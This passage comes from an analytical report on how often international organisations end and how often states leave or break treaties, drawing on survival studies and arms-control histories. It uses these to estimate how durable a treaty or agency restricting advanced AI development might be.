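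Size raises a similar difficulty. Twenty additional members are associated with roughly half the hazard of ending, but some of this apparent effect may be reverse causation. Useful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them, and the model uses the number of members at the end of an organisation's life (or the latest count for those that still exist). Counting members before a shock avoids that part of the problem. In 1914, the organisations that later ended averaged 7 members and the survivors 14. In 1939 the averages were closer, at 20 and 23, although 40% of organisations with fewer than ten members ended, compared with only 15% of those with more than twenty.

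Even an early membership count cannot separate the effect of an organisation's size from that of its usefulness. Recruiting a hundred states with no advanced AI industry would make an AI treaty more durable if broad membership itself helps, but would do little if such states join only because an organisation is already working well.

The number of staff may matter more than the number of members. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with more than 50 staff had a far lower risk of outright death. For the period since 1945, their coefficient implies a hazard about 90% lower. Only four of the large organisations in their sample had died. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022), which looked specifically for such cases, found 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815, a considerably lower rate than for minor ones. Staff can help an organisation survive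 by finding compromises among members and lobbying for money. But governments also hire more staff for organisations they value, and Debre and Dijkstra do not claim to know the direction of causation.

Measurement problems could also exaggerate the effect. Exact staff numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had ended. Where numbers were missing, Debre and Dijkstra counted an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, so they may have misclassified some large, forgotten failures. But they also checked older yearbooks and found that organisations rarely crossed the 50-person line, so staff cuts shortly before an organisation ended are probably not the main explanation for the effect.

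One of the four organisations with large staffs that closed, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is an awkward precedent for AI. It closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, was competing for the same work, rather than because of a war or a collapsing empire.

Debre and Dijkstra found that features meant to provide flexibility, such as withdrawal clauses, amendment clauses and vaguely worded mandates, had no detectable effect on survival. Majority voting was associated with a high risk of death in roughly the first ten years and a lower one later. They also found no significant effect from war between members, which seems to contradict the clusters of deaths around the world wars. But their sample contained only 36 deaths, and the uncertainty around their main estimate is wide enough that war could cut the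 risk of death by two-thirds or multiply it by 2.6. Their result is therefore weak evidence against an effect that is clear in the figures by decade.

### Economic crises

Of 448 international organisations, 73 died between 1970 and 2014, not counting successions and mergers. Organisations were less likely to die the more currency, banking and government-debt crises their members had suffered, whereas in the repeated game a slump weakens an agreement. In a hazard model of these deaths, an organisation has an 86% chance of lasting sixty years if its members have no crises, and a 97% chance if they have six or seven a year in total.

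A likely reason is that governments in trouble want help. In the mid-2000s few countries needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, and some critics wanted to close it. After the 2008 crisis, its members greatly increased its funding. The pattern fits this explanation. The effect is large for organisations with an economic mandate, whose chance of lasting sixty years rises from about 70% to 97%, and it is strongest for currency crises, which spread easily between countries. Larger organisations have more members in crisis and also last longer, but the effect remained after an adjustment for size.

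An AI agency is unlikely to get the same benefit. There was no detectable effect for security, social or technical organisations, and an agency that restricts AI has nothing to lend to a government in a recession. A crisis caused by AI, however, would fall more directly within the agency's remit. Debre and Dijkstra, in *Immune to COVID?*, studied how 75 major international organisations responded to the pandemic and found that many had used it as an opportunity. A serious AI accident might likewise strengthen the agency responsible for preventing such accidents, unless governments decided that the agency had failed.

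The Great Depression shows why relying on the record since 1970 is risky. Between 1929 and 1938, 29% of technical organisations ended, compared with 24% of the others. It was the only period of upheaval in which technical organisations did worse. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suspects that a lack of money was the cause but has not confirmed it. Her case studies support the idea that an independent income helps organisations survive. The International Bureau of Education issued postage stamps during the Second World War to pay for sending books to prisoners. The Bank for International Settlements, founded in 1930 largely to handle German war reparations, lost that task two years later, and its profits had halved by 1939. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference called for its liquidation. It is still open because it had its own income and European central bankers wanted to keep it as a place to cooperate.

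The Bank survived by turning to its second task after the first disappeared. An AI inspectorate that lost its original task and turned to another would also count as a survivor in every dataset described here. Gowan (2025) considers what the historical research implies for the United Nations, whose resources have shrunk sharply. He expects the system to survive the crisis with major changes, but sees a risk that officials and diplomats will not agree in time on which parts to preserve.

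### Whether an AI agency is a technical body

An AI agency could fall into either the category with the highest survival rate in these records or the one with the lowest, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni classifies each organisation by its main function. The security category includes disarmament organisations as well as alliances, while research and technical support form a separate category. An inspectorate enforcing a ban on training runs would therefore probably count as a security body, and an organisation writing test methods as a technical one.

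Suppose a technical AI body had a yearly hazard of 0.3%, a figure chosen only for illustration. It would have a 91% chance of lasting thirty years. A security body with 3.8 times that hazard would have a 71% chance. Classifying an agency as a security body rather than a technical one would therefore raise its estimated risk of ending outright in that period from 9% to 29%. These estimates don't account for the agency's leaders, budget or rivals.

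The difference depends on what happens in the world, as the death rates that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives for each period show.

| Period | Technical organisations lost | Other organisations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 11% | 46% |
| 1929–1938 | 29% | 24% |
| 1939–1949 | 16% | 38% |
| 1956–1967 | 19% | 19% |
| 1968–1978 | 6% | 12% |
| 1979–1988 | 4% | 7% |
| 1989–1998 | 9% | 18% |

No organisation ended between 1924 and 1928, so the first three rows cover every organisation that ended from 1914 to 1949. Multiplying the survival rates in those rows gives a technical organisation about a 53% chance of surviving the whole period and any other organisation about 25%. As a rough check, 18 of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914 (38%) survived both wars. Several of the technical organisations that ended between 1956 and 1967 had linked colonial powers with their former colonies, and newly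 independent governments may have seen them as tools of foreign influence.

The founders of an AI body can choose its mandate but not how governments will see its work. The International Copyright Organization had a fairly technical job, 14 members on four continents and a calm period to work in. It closed in 1971, less than twenty years after its founding, because richer book-exporting countries and poorer book-importing ones could not agree on who should pay. Model testing could cause a similar dispute if the results decided which countries could buy advanced chips. The subject of a testing body might also become a military matter, as happened with the railway conference. I would use the technical rate for an AI body only while its findings had little effect on the balance of power, and the security rate for any body that could stop a leading state from training a model.

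Founders might try to get the better survival rate by putting the testing and the prohibition in separate organisations. The testing body would then be more likely to survive a quarrel between the great powers, and its expertise would make a new agreement quicker to build. But the body enforcing the prohibition would still face the survival rate of security organisations, and its failure would let dangerous training resume.

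## How often states leave organisations and treaties, and what follows

Records of which organisations survive count an organisation as alive even if its most important member has left, so they can't show how often members leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, by the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), draws on a record of departures.

### A rare event, worldwide

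Organisations don't report membership changes to any common register, so the two researchers searched news databases and archives. Their data cover 198 countries and 534 organisations, chosen by much the same criteria as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's. They found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions that other members imposed. Withdrawals averaged three to four a year across all countries, with no recent rise. The researchers could have missed a small state quietly leaving an obscure body, but they are very unlikely to have missed a great power's exit.

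Withdrawal looks less rare over the life of a single organisation. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, a survival study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), reports that at least one member announced a withdrawal in 1.4% of the years that organisations were running. If that rate held steady, an organisation would have about a one-in-three chance of such an announcement within thirty years. This estimate is rough because withdrawals cluster, but a treaty that needs all its members would have to plan for a withdrawal.

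States threaten to leave much more often than they actually leave, and they carry out only about one in ten threats. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, then dropped the threat after negotiating lower costs for itself. Withdrawal data omit threats that succeed in this way. If a leading AI power used such a threat to obtain a higher limit on training runs, the treaty would offer less protection even though no member had left.

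### Why states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret most withdrawals as bargaining. A dissatisfied government usually begins by arguing, voting or using its financial contributions as leverage, and leaves only when that fails. States are more likely to leave if their preferences have moved away from other members' or if their power is declining. A declining state can expect to have less bargaining power later, so it has reason to press its demands now, while a rising state gains by waiting.

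In the repeated game, by contrast, the danger came from a state that had grown stronger. The withdrawal data don't rule this out, because many of the cases are quarrels over dues, quotas or policies in which the departing state wanted better terms. A state that left an AI treaty to build superintelligence would want the technology, and the other members would have little to offer it.

Nationalism and populism did not predict withdrawal on average, since most nationalist and populist governments stay in the organisations they complain about. The researchers accept that nationalism contributed to some withdrawals. They also found no link between an organisation's authority and the number of states that leave it, but Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, whom they cite, found that organisations with more authority lose more members. The disagreement matters for AI because an inspectorate that could stop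 a training run would have far more authority than most international bodies.

Geopolitical upheaval has produced the clearest clusters of withdrawals. Germany, Japan, Italy and their partners made most of the withdrawals between 1935 and 1940, and Eastern European states made most of those between 1949 and 1952. Money has sometimes played a part too. Canada left three organisations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, during a shortage of foreign currency, and rejoined once its finances had improved. These cases fit the prediction that countries withdraw more often in slumps, but they are too few to establish it.

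### What happens to the organisation

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether an organisation was more likely to die in the year after a member announced that it was leaving. They used the same kind of proportional hazards model as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, with her controls for region, mandate and membership. Their data cover 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, not counting those that merged or had a successor. The multiples and ranges below are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

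| Withdrawal announced the year before | Coefficient | Hazard multiple | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| By any member | 0.455 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| By each additional member | 0.264 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| By a founding member | 1.664 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 20 |
| By an economically powerful member | −36.989 | practically 0 | not meaningful |

The researchers conclude that withdrawals in general do not make an organisation's death more likely, but their estimate is too imprecise to show that. It is compatible with anything from a 60% reduction in the risk to a sixfold increase. The simple counts are more reassuring, since only about 13% of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's death at any later date. However, only 7% of deaths followed a withdrawal, so keeping all its members does not make an organisation safe.

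Organisations that lose a founding member have five times the risk of death. A founder's departure may damage an organisation's legitimacy, or founders may leave because the organisation is already failing. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, did not sign its renewed agreement in 1982. By then, new technology had reduced demand for tin, and by 1985 the council could no longer support the price, so it would probably have failed even if both countries had stayed.

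The most surprising result, that organisations seem to survive better after a powerful member leaves, is poor evidence that such departures help. A powerful member is one whose economy is in the top fifth by size or among the organisation's three largest. Taken literally, the coefficient of −37 would make death almost impossible in the year after such a departure. Estimates this extreme usually arise when a group contains no deaths, and this group has only 100 withdrawals. Organisations die at a rate of about 0.7% a year, so 100 such years would pass without a death about half the time even if the departures made no difference. Five of the 51 organisations that powerful states left did eventually die.

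Neither the founder result nor the powerful-member result is statistically significant when the researchers date withdrawals from the day they took effect. The two results also conflict for AI, because the United States and China would probably be both founders and powerful members of any serious treaty. If either left, one result would predict that the treaty collapses and the other that it survives.

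Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute an organisation's survival after a powerful member leaves partly to how the remaining states react. When the United States left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget, cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But a later brief by the two researchers records that Britain left in 2012 and that eight more countries, including Denmark, followed by 2017. The organisation still exists, so in the survival data it is a success throughout.

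### How long absences last

About half of the states that leave an organisation come back, according to the 2026 brief, though the 2024 study puts the share at 40%. Some recent leavers may still return, so the final share could be higher. The 2024 study also found that organisations were less likely to cease to exist if the departing state later returned. That comparison is partly circular, because a state can only return to an organisation that still exists.

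The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six. For protection against a catastrophe, how long a state stays away matters more than whether it eventually returns.

| Organisation | Withdrawal announced | Return | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Council for the Exploration of the Sea | 1919 | 1971 | 52 |
| INTERPOL | 1950 | 1958 | 8 |
| International Labour Organization | 1975 | 1980 | 5 |
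| UNESCO | 1983 | 2003 | 20 |
| International Coffee Organization | 1993 | 2005 | 12 |
| International Exhibition Bureau | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |

The median time between announcing a withdrawal and returning is 14 years. The absences were somewhat shorter, because a withdrawal usually takes effect a year or two after its announcement, but even the shortest lasted years. Scher and colleagues estimated that a lead in AI can vanish in about six months. If so, an AI power that left a treaty for as long as the United States left the International Labour Organization would have ample time to build what the treaty forbade.

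A state that rejoins may leave again. The United States left UNESCO again in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave once more on 31 December 2026. By then it will have spent more than half of the previous 43 years outside the organisation. The last three reversals each followed a change of president.

### Leaving treaties, and what it costs

Many treaties have no organisation attached, and states leave these too. The political scientist Averell Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted withdrawals from 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Of the withdrawals, 572 were unilateral, meaning that one state left while the others remained bound. That is fewer than one unilateral withdrawal for every hundred ratifications. In 222 cases the state was the first to leave the treaty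 unilaterally. Schmidt's figures for each subject give the following rates (a treaty can belong to more than one subject).

| Subject | Treaties | First unilateral exits | Exits per 100 treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19 |
| Economics | 1,049 | 121 | 12 |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 9 |
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4 |

Security treaties have the lowest withdrawal rate, although security organisations have the highest death rate. This may be because states value these treaties more, but states may also break them without saying so. The data leave out governments that stop complying without sending a formal notice. They also leave out two-country treaties, which include much of American and Russian arms control. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer has suggested that open withdrawal can signal respect for the rules, because the state could have cheated instead. Open withdrawal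 also gives the other members a warning.

Schmidt mainly asked whether leaving a treaty damages a state's later relations. He compared the treaty's remaining members with countries that had never joined it but had cooperated and traded with the leaver to a similar extent before the exit. He counted how many of the leaver's other treaties each group later ratified. Over the seven years from the exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer than the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means 339 ratifications instead of 368, or about one fewer per country.

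That is a small loss. Finke assumed that states would comply with an AI treaty mainly to protect their reputations, but a government that expected a decisive lead in AI would be unlikely to give up that lead for the sake of 29 ratifications. Schmidt's average includes exits from treaties that nobody cared about, and he found a larger effect for exits that attracted more public attention. Leaving a prominent AI treaty would therefore have a larger effect than the average. When France left NATO's agreement on the status of foreign forces in 1966, its allies reacted angrily and tried to punish it, even though they had known of the plan.

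Countries outside the treaty did not reduce their cooperation with the country that left. This gives founders a reason to recruit states with no advanced AI industry, since each additional member is another country that might react to a withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, add that after a country leaves an organisation, risk-rating firms are more likely to downgrade it and it is less often elected to a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council. The second penalty would not affect the United States or China, which have permanent seats.

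### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 31 United Nations bodies and 35 others, and says that government departments are to stop participating in and funding them. The order resulted from a review that Trump began in February 2025. IISD, a research institute, reports that the review is still going on.

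The withdrawals have taken legal effect more slowly. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to treaty members, dates the US departure from the Paris Agreement on climate change to 27 January 2026, a year after notification. That withdrawal preceded the list of 66. The older climate convention is on the list, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the US departure from it to 27 February 2027. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) reports that the United States has also left the World Health Organization. In September 2026 it gave notice to the Group of States against Corruption, which only Russia and Belarus had left before.

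A state can stop cooperating well before it legally leaves a treaty or organisation. Scientific American reports that the United States sent no delegation to the climate talks in Brazil in late 2025, while it was still a party to both climate treaties.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the list of 66 bodies the United States is leaving is less of a break with the past than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization. Most of the entries from outside the United Nations are forums, funds or programmes. Some of the United Nations entries have no member states to withdraw, such as the United Nations University, which published the researchers' brief. The United States is staying in the United Nations itself and the World Bank, where it has the most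 influence. The withdrawals also fit the finding that states leave when their preferences diverge from other members'.

The recent pace of withdrawals fits the historical record much less well. The brief names four formal organisations from the list. Adding the World Health Organization and UNESCO makes at least six that the United States decided to leave in about a year. That is more than all countries together left in an average year between 1914 and 2022, and half as many as the United States left between 1919 and 2011. If it belonged to an average of fifty organisations in that earlier period, a figure chosen for illustration, its yearly chance of leaving any one of them was about 0.26%. Leaving six out of ninety in a year is a rate of 6.7%, about 25 times as high. A membership would have a 93% chance of lasting thirty years at the old rate, but only a 76% chance of lasting one four-year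 presidential term at the new one.

A government that valued an AI treaty would be less likely to leave it than to leave a timber organisation, so 6.7% should not be read as a forecast for AI treaties. But the jump shows that a century's average is a poor guide to what a particular government will do. The researchers' data end in 2022. In 2025 they wrote that a mass American exit would depart from the usual pattern, although withdrawals had peaked in a similar way around the world wars.

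In Swissinfo's *Five ways Trump's climate rollback could affect the world*, the Swiss climate ambassador said in early 2026 that no other country had announced it would follow the United States out of the Paris Agreement, which still covered almost 90% of global emissions. But by October, Associated Press' *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reported a United Nations finding that the world was heading for more warming than experts had projected a year earlier, and that the United States was a big reason.

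At the climate talks in November, an 18-member delegation from the US House of Representatives pressed for the country to rejoin the Paris Agreement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The United States has rejoined once before, in February 2021, after Trump's first withdrawal.

### When one member is indispensable

A climate treaty can still limit warming after a large member leaves, because every tonne of carbon dioxide that the other members avoid emitting helps. The United States, for example, produces only about 13% of annual global emissions. A ban on superintelligence can't partly succeed in this way if Scher and colleagues are right that one developer anywhere could endanger everyone. If the leading AI power left, nearly all of the ban's protection could be lost at once.

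The nearest parallels to an AI treaty are organisations whose purpose depended on a few members. The International Bauxite Association collapsed after Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's bauxite (the ore used to make aluminium), announced its departure in 1991. The International Whaling Commission survived when Japan left over its ban on commercial whaling. Its remaining members are more united, and it may escape decades of deadlock, but the ban no longer binds Japan. If the leading developer left an AI treaty, the remaining members might also agree more easily while the treaty covered less AI development.

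The survival study's main analysis excludes the cases most like a treaty between two AI powers. When an organisation has very few members, a withdrawal can end it by definition, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas removed two small bodies. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that ended in 1979 when Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left and Britain was the only remaining member. Removing it makes sense in a study of whether withdrawals cause organisations to die, but a forecast for a two-power treaty has to include such endings.

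Even a larger organisation that is likely to last could offer unreliable protection, because indispensable members may leave. Suppose an AI body has a 0.3% chance of ending each year, and two indispensable members each have a 1% chance of leaving, with all three risks independent. If withdrawals never end the body, it has a 91% chance of lasting thirty years, but only a 50% chance of doing so with both members inside the whole time. Some gaps in membership would be harmless, but only if the member returned within the breakout time.

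## Arms-control treaties under changes of leader, power and technology

The closest precedents for an AI agreement between two leading powers are the treaties that have limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, because each side gave up weapons it might have wanted and either could end the agreement by leaving. Schmidt's count leaves out most of these treaties. There are too few of them to fit a hazard model, but their histories show how protection lapsed. Treaties with many members add some cases in which protection lasted.

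The table covers nine treaties, sorted by the cause that did most to end or weaken each. Several causes contributed in most cases, so the sorting is partly a judgement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) appears twice, once for North Korea's exit and once for the treaty as a whole.

| Main cause | Treaty and life span | Shock | Legal route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Open Skies (observation flights), US a party 2002–2020 | President Trump's objections to Russian breaches | Six months' notice | Russia left in 2021; the others remain |
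| Technical change | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972–2002 | Spread of long-range missiles, then a new US president | Six months' notice | Treaty ended |
| Rivalry | Washington Naval Treaty, 1923–1936 | Japan's demand for equality | Two years' notice | Treaty ended for all five powers |
| Rivalry | New START (long-range nuclear weapons), 2011–2026 | War in Ukraine, China's build-up | Suspension, then expiry | No successor |
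| Rivalry | Mine Ban Treaty, 1999 to now | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Six months' notice | Five states left; 162 remain |
| Covert cheating | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1988–2019 | A forbidden Russian missile | Six months' notice | Treaty ended |
| Covert cheating | Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 to now | Secret Soviet programme | None | Treaty stayed in force during the breach |
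| Covert cheating | NPT, North Korea a party 1985–2003 | Hidden nuclear work | Article X | Nuclear test in 2006 |
| Survived | NPT, 1970 to now | End of the Cold War, wars involving members | Indefinite extension in 1995 | 191 parties |
| Survived | Montreal Protocol (ozone), 1989 to now | New science, illegal production | Repeated tightening | No withdrawals |

### Article X and the right to leave

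Arms-control treaties usually let members withdraw. The best-known withdrawal clause is Article X of the NPT, the treaty that forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The wording goes back to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, and it has been reused in drafts of AI treaties.

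A state that wants to leave the treaty decides for itself whether its "supreme interests" justify withdrawal. In practice, the clause restrains a government mainly by making it wait.

North Korea has used Article X twice. It first gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. American diplomats negotiated during the three-month notice period, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. A deal the next year froze its plutonium production for eight years. This is the only case in the table in which a notice period gave diplomats time to keep a state in a treaty.

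The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the following day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Members have never agreed on whether this was lawful, and the United Nations' count of 191 parties still includes North Korea. The legal dispute made no practical difference. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb that October.

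### New presidents and old treaties

The ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only token defences against long-range missiles, so that neither could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation. President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal in December 2001, arguing that the rivalry behind the treaty was over and that the country now had to defend itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Missile technology had spread, but his predecessor, Bill Clinton, had faced much the same facts and put off deciding whether to build missile defences. The change of president therefore probably determined when the treaty ended.

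Relations with Russia were unusually good at the time. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and within six months the two presidents had signed a new treaty to cut deployed warheads. The damage came later. Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, and in 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons as the answer to American missile defences. Someone judging the withdrawal in 2003 would have missed most of this damage.

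The Open Skies Treaty let 34 countries make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. It did not give the 120 days' warning that Congress had required by law before any such notice. Joe Biden criticised the exit as a candidate but decided not to rejoin as president, and Russia left too. The United States did return to UNESCO and the Paris Agreement, but a new president was not enough to restore the Open Skies Treaty once both sides had begun to distrust it.

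Histories of failure can make changes of leader look more dangerous than they usually are, because they leave out the changes that treaties survived. The ABM Treaty lasted through five changes of American president, and the president who took office at the sixth ended it. The United States joined seven of the treaties in the table after 1970 (ABM, INF, Open Skies, New START, the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol). Counted separately for each treaty, there were 42 changes of president while these treaties were in force, and in four cases, or about one in ten, the incoming president withdrew or let the treaty expire. A treaty lasting thirty years would face about five such changes, so at that rate it would have roughly a 60% chance of keeping the United States as a member. The count ignores changes of leader in other countries, and seven hand-picked treaties are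 a poor sample.

### Rivals who no longer accept the terms

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in 1922, limited the battleship tonnages of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan's chief negotiator, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure because he thought his country would lose a building race with the United States. Many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating, and in the early 1930s they gained control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave notice of termination, which under the treaty's terms ended it for all five powers. By then Japanese designers were working on battleships nearly twice the permitted size.

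Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that declining states are more likely to leave organisations. Japan was a growing power, so it better fits the repeated game, in which a stronger state expects to do well after an agreement collapses. Japan was wrong to expect this. Katō had correctly judged the capacity of American shipyards, and in 1940 Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the US fleet. A state can still leave a treaty that serves its interests if its leaders misjudge what an arms race would bring.

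Two years' notice gave the other powers time to respond, because a large battleship took about four years to build. Later treaties have much shorter notice periods, and if a gap in AI can be closed in six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, there would be little time to respond.

New START shows how a treaty can lose its protections one at a time before it legally ends. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. The two sides also inspected each other's bases and, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements. The treaty nearly expired in February 2021, but Biden, two weeks into his presidency, agreed to the single five-year extension it allowed.

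Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, and his conditions for resuming it included an end to American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States followed. Even so, both sides stayed close to the numerical limits for almost six years after inspections stopped. In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists quotes American government reports that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number in 2024 but made no large-scale move above it. Satellites helped sustain this restraint, because missile silos and submarines are hard to hide.

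Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he said "if it expires, it expires" and promised a better agreement. The United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that negotiators had discussed an informal six-month understanding, which Russia confirmed and American officials did not. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

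Nothing had replaced the treaty by the end of the year. In August the newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had turned down the Russian offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. Putin said that the statement set no ambitious goals, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

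China never joined New START, and its role resembles the situation Finke imagined for an AI treaty, in which a state outside the agreement catches up with its leading members. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites American estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to a little over 600 warheads, and could reach 1,000 by 2030. American officials came to see limits that had seemed fair between two powers as a handicap against two rivals at once.

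How much protection has been lost depends on how fast each side could add weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Putting 400 to 500 more warheads on submarines would take many months, and reloading empty missile silos would take several years. At most, both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals. That would be dangerous, but a head start of a few months, which might be decisive in AI, would probably not be decisive here because each country can already destroy the other.

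Strictly speaking, there were earlier gaps in the treaty limits on these weapons, although the Federation describes the expiry as the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped them. The first limits expired in 1977, the Senate never approved their replacement, and the next treaty to reduce long-range weapons did not take effect until 1994. The two sides largely kept to the old or unapproved limits anyway until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Informal restraint can thus cover a gap between treaties for some time, but the restraint Russia offered in 2026 includes no inspections and depends on the United States doing the same.

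### Five exits at once

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to use, make or store landmines designed to injure people. Russia never joined. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. In its formal notice (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025), Poland objected to the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". It had accepted the ban when an attack seemed unlikely, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed its assessment.

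All five states gave notice of withdrawal within eight weeks, between 27 June and 20 August 2025, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Such a cluster would be almost impossible if each member's departure were an independent risk. But these governments feared the same neighbour, and four of them had recommended leaving in a joint statement. If two countries in an AI treaty feared the same third country, their chances of leaving would likewise be linked.

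The Mine Ban Treaty has a stricter exit clause than the NPT. A state at war when its six months' notice ends has to stay until the war is over. The clause did not keep Ukraine within the rules. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't permit, and the other members rejected the move. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) cites a monitoring report that Ukraine has been making and using mines, including some produced on 3D printers and dropped from drones. The clause may also encourage states that fear a war to leave before it starts.

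The other members expressed "regret" at the withdrawals, and New Zealand and four other countries complained that this was too mild. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, starting in 2026, and Finland intends to begin producing a million in 2028. The treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined recently during a conflict. The ban may matter as much as before to a civilian in Lebanon, but it has largely gone on the Russian border, where armies are most likely to want mines.

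### Cheating without leaving

A state can also break a treaty and remain a member. The Soviet Union was one of the three official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention. While the convention was still awaiting ratification, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but the convention provided no inspectors to check.

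A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. In the repeated-game model, the yearly chance of discovery was so low that even a modest gain made cheating worthwhile. Fear of the other side also played a part. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed a secret American programme existed. Inspections in both countries could have exposed the Soviet programme and reassured its scientists that the American one had ended.

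The INF Treaty had much better inspections. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors watched. The treaty provided for inspections only until 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and five years of complaints achieved nothing. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and American officials also pointed out that China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the banned type.

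Barrett's doubt about threats that would also hurt the country making them applies here. The main penalty available to the United States was to end the treaty, but doing so also released Russia from a limit it was already breaking. The United States gained the same freedom, and it tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended.

Some breaches end without destroying the agreement. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the ABM Treaty forbade one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, but under Mikhail Gorbachev it admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Yeltsin's admission about germ weapons also followed a change of leader. New leaders can repair an agreement as well as end one, especially if they don't need to defend what their predecessors did.

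All of these disputes lasted years, even when the evidence was good. The radar dispute took six years from discovery to admission, and the INF missile dispute was never resolved. An AI inspectorate could detect a forbidden training run quickly and still fail if governments then spent five years arguing about it.

### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted

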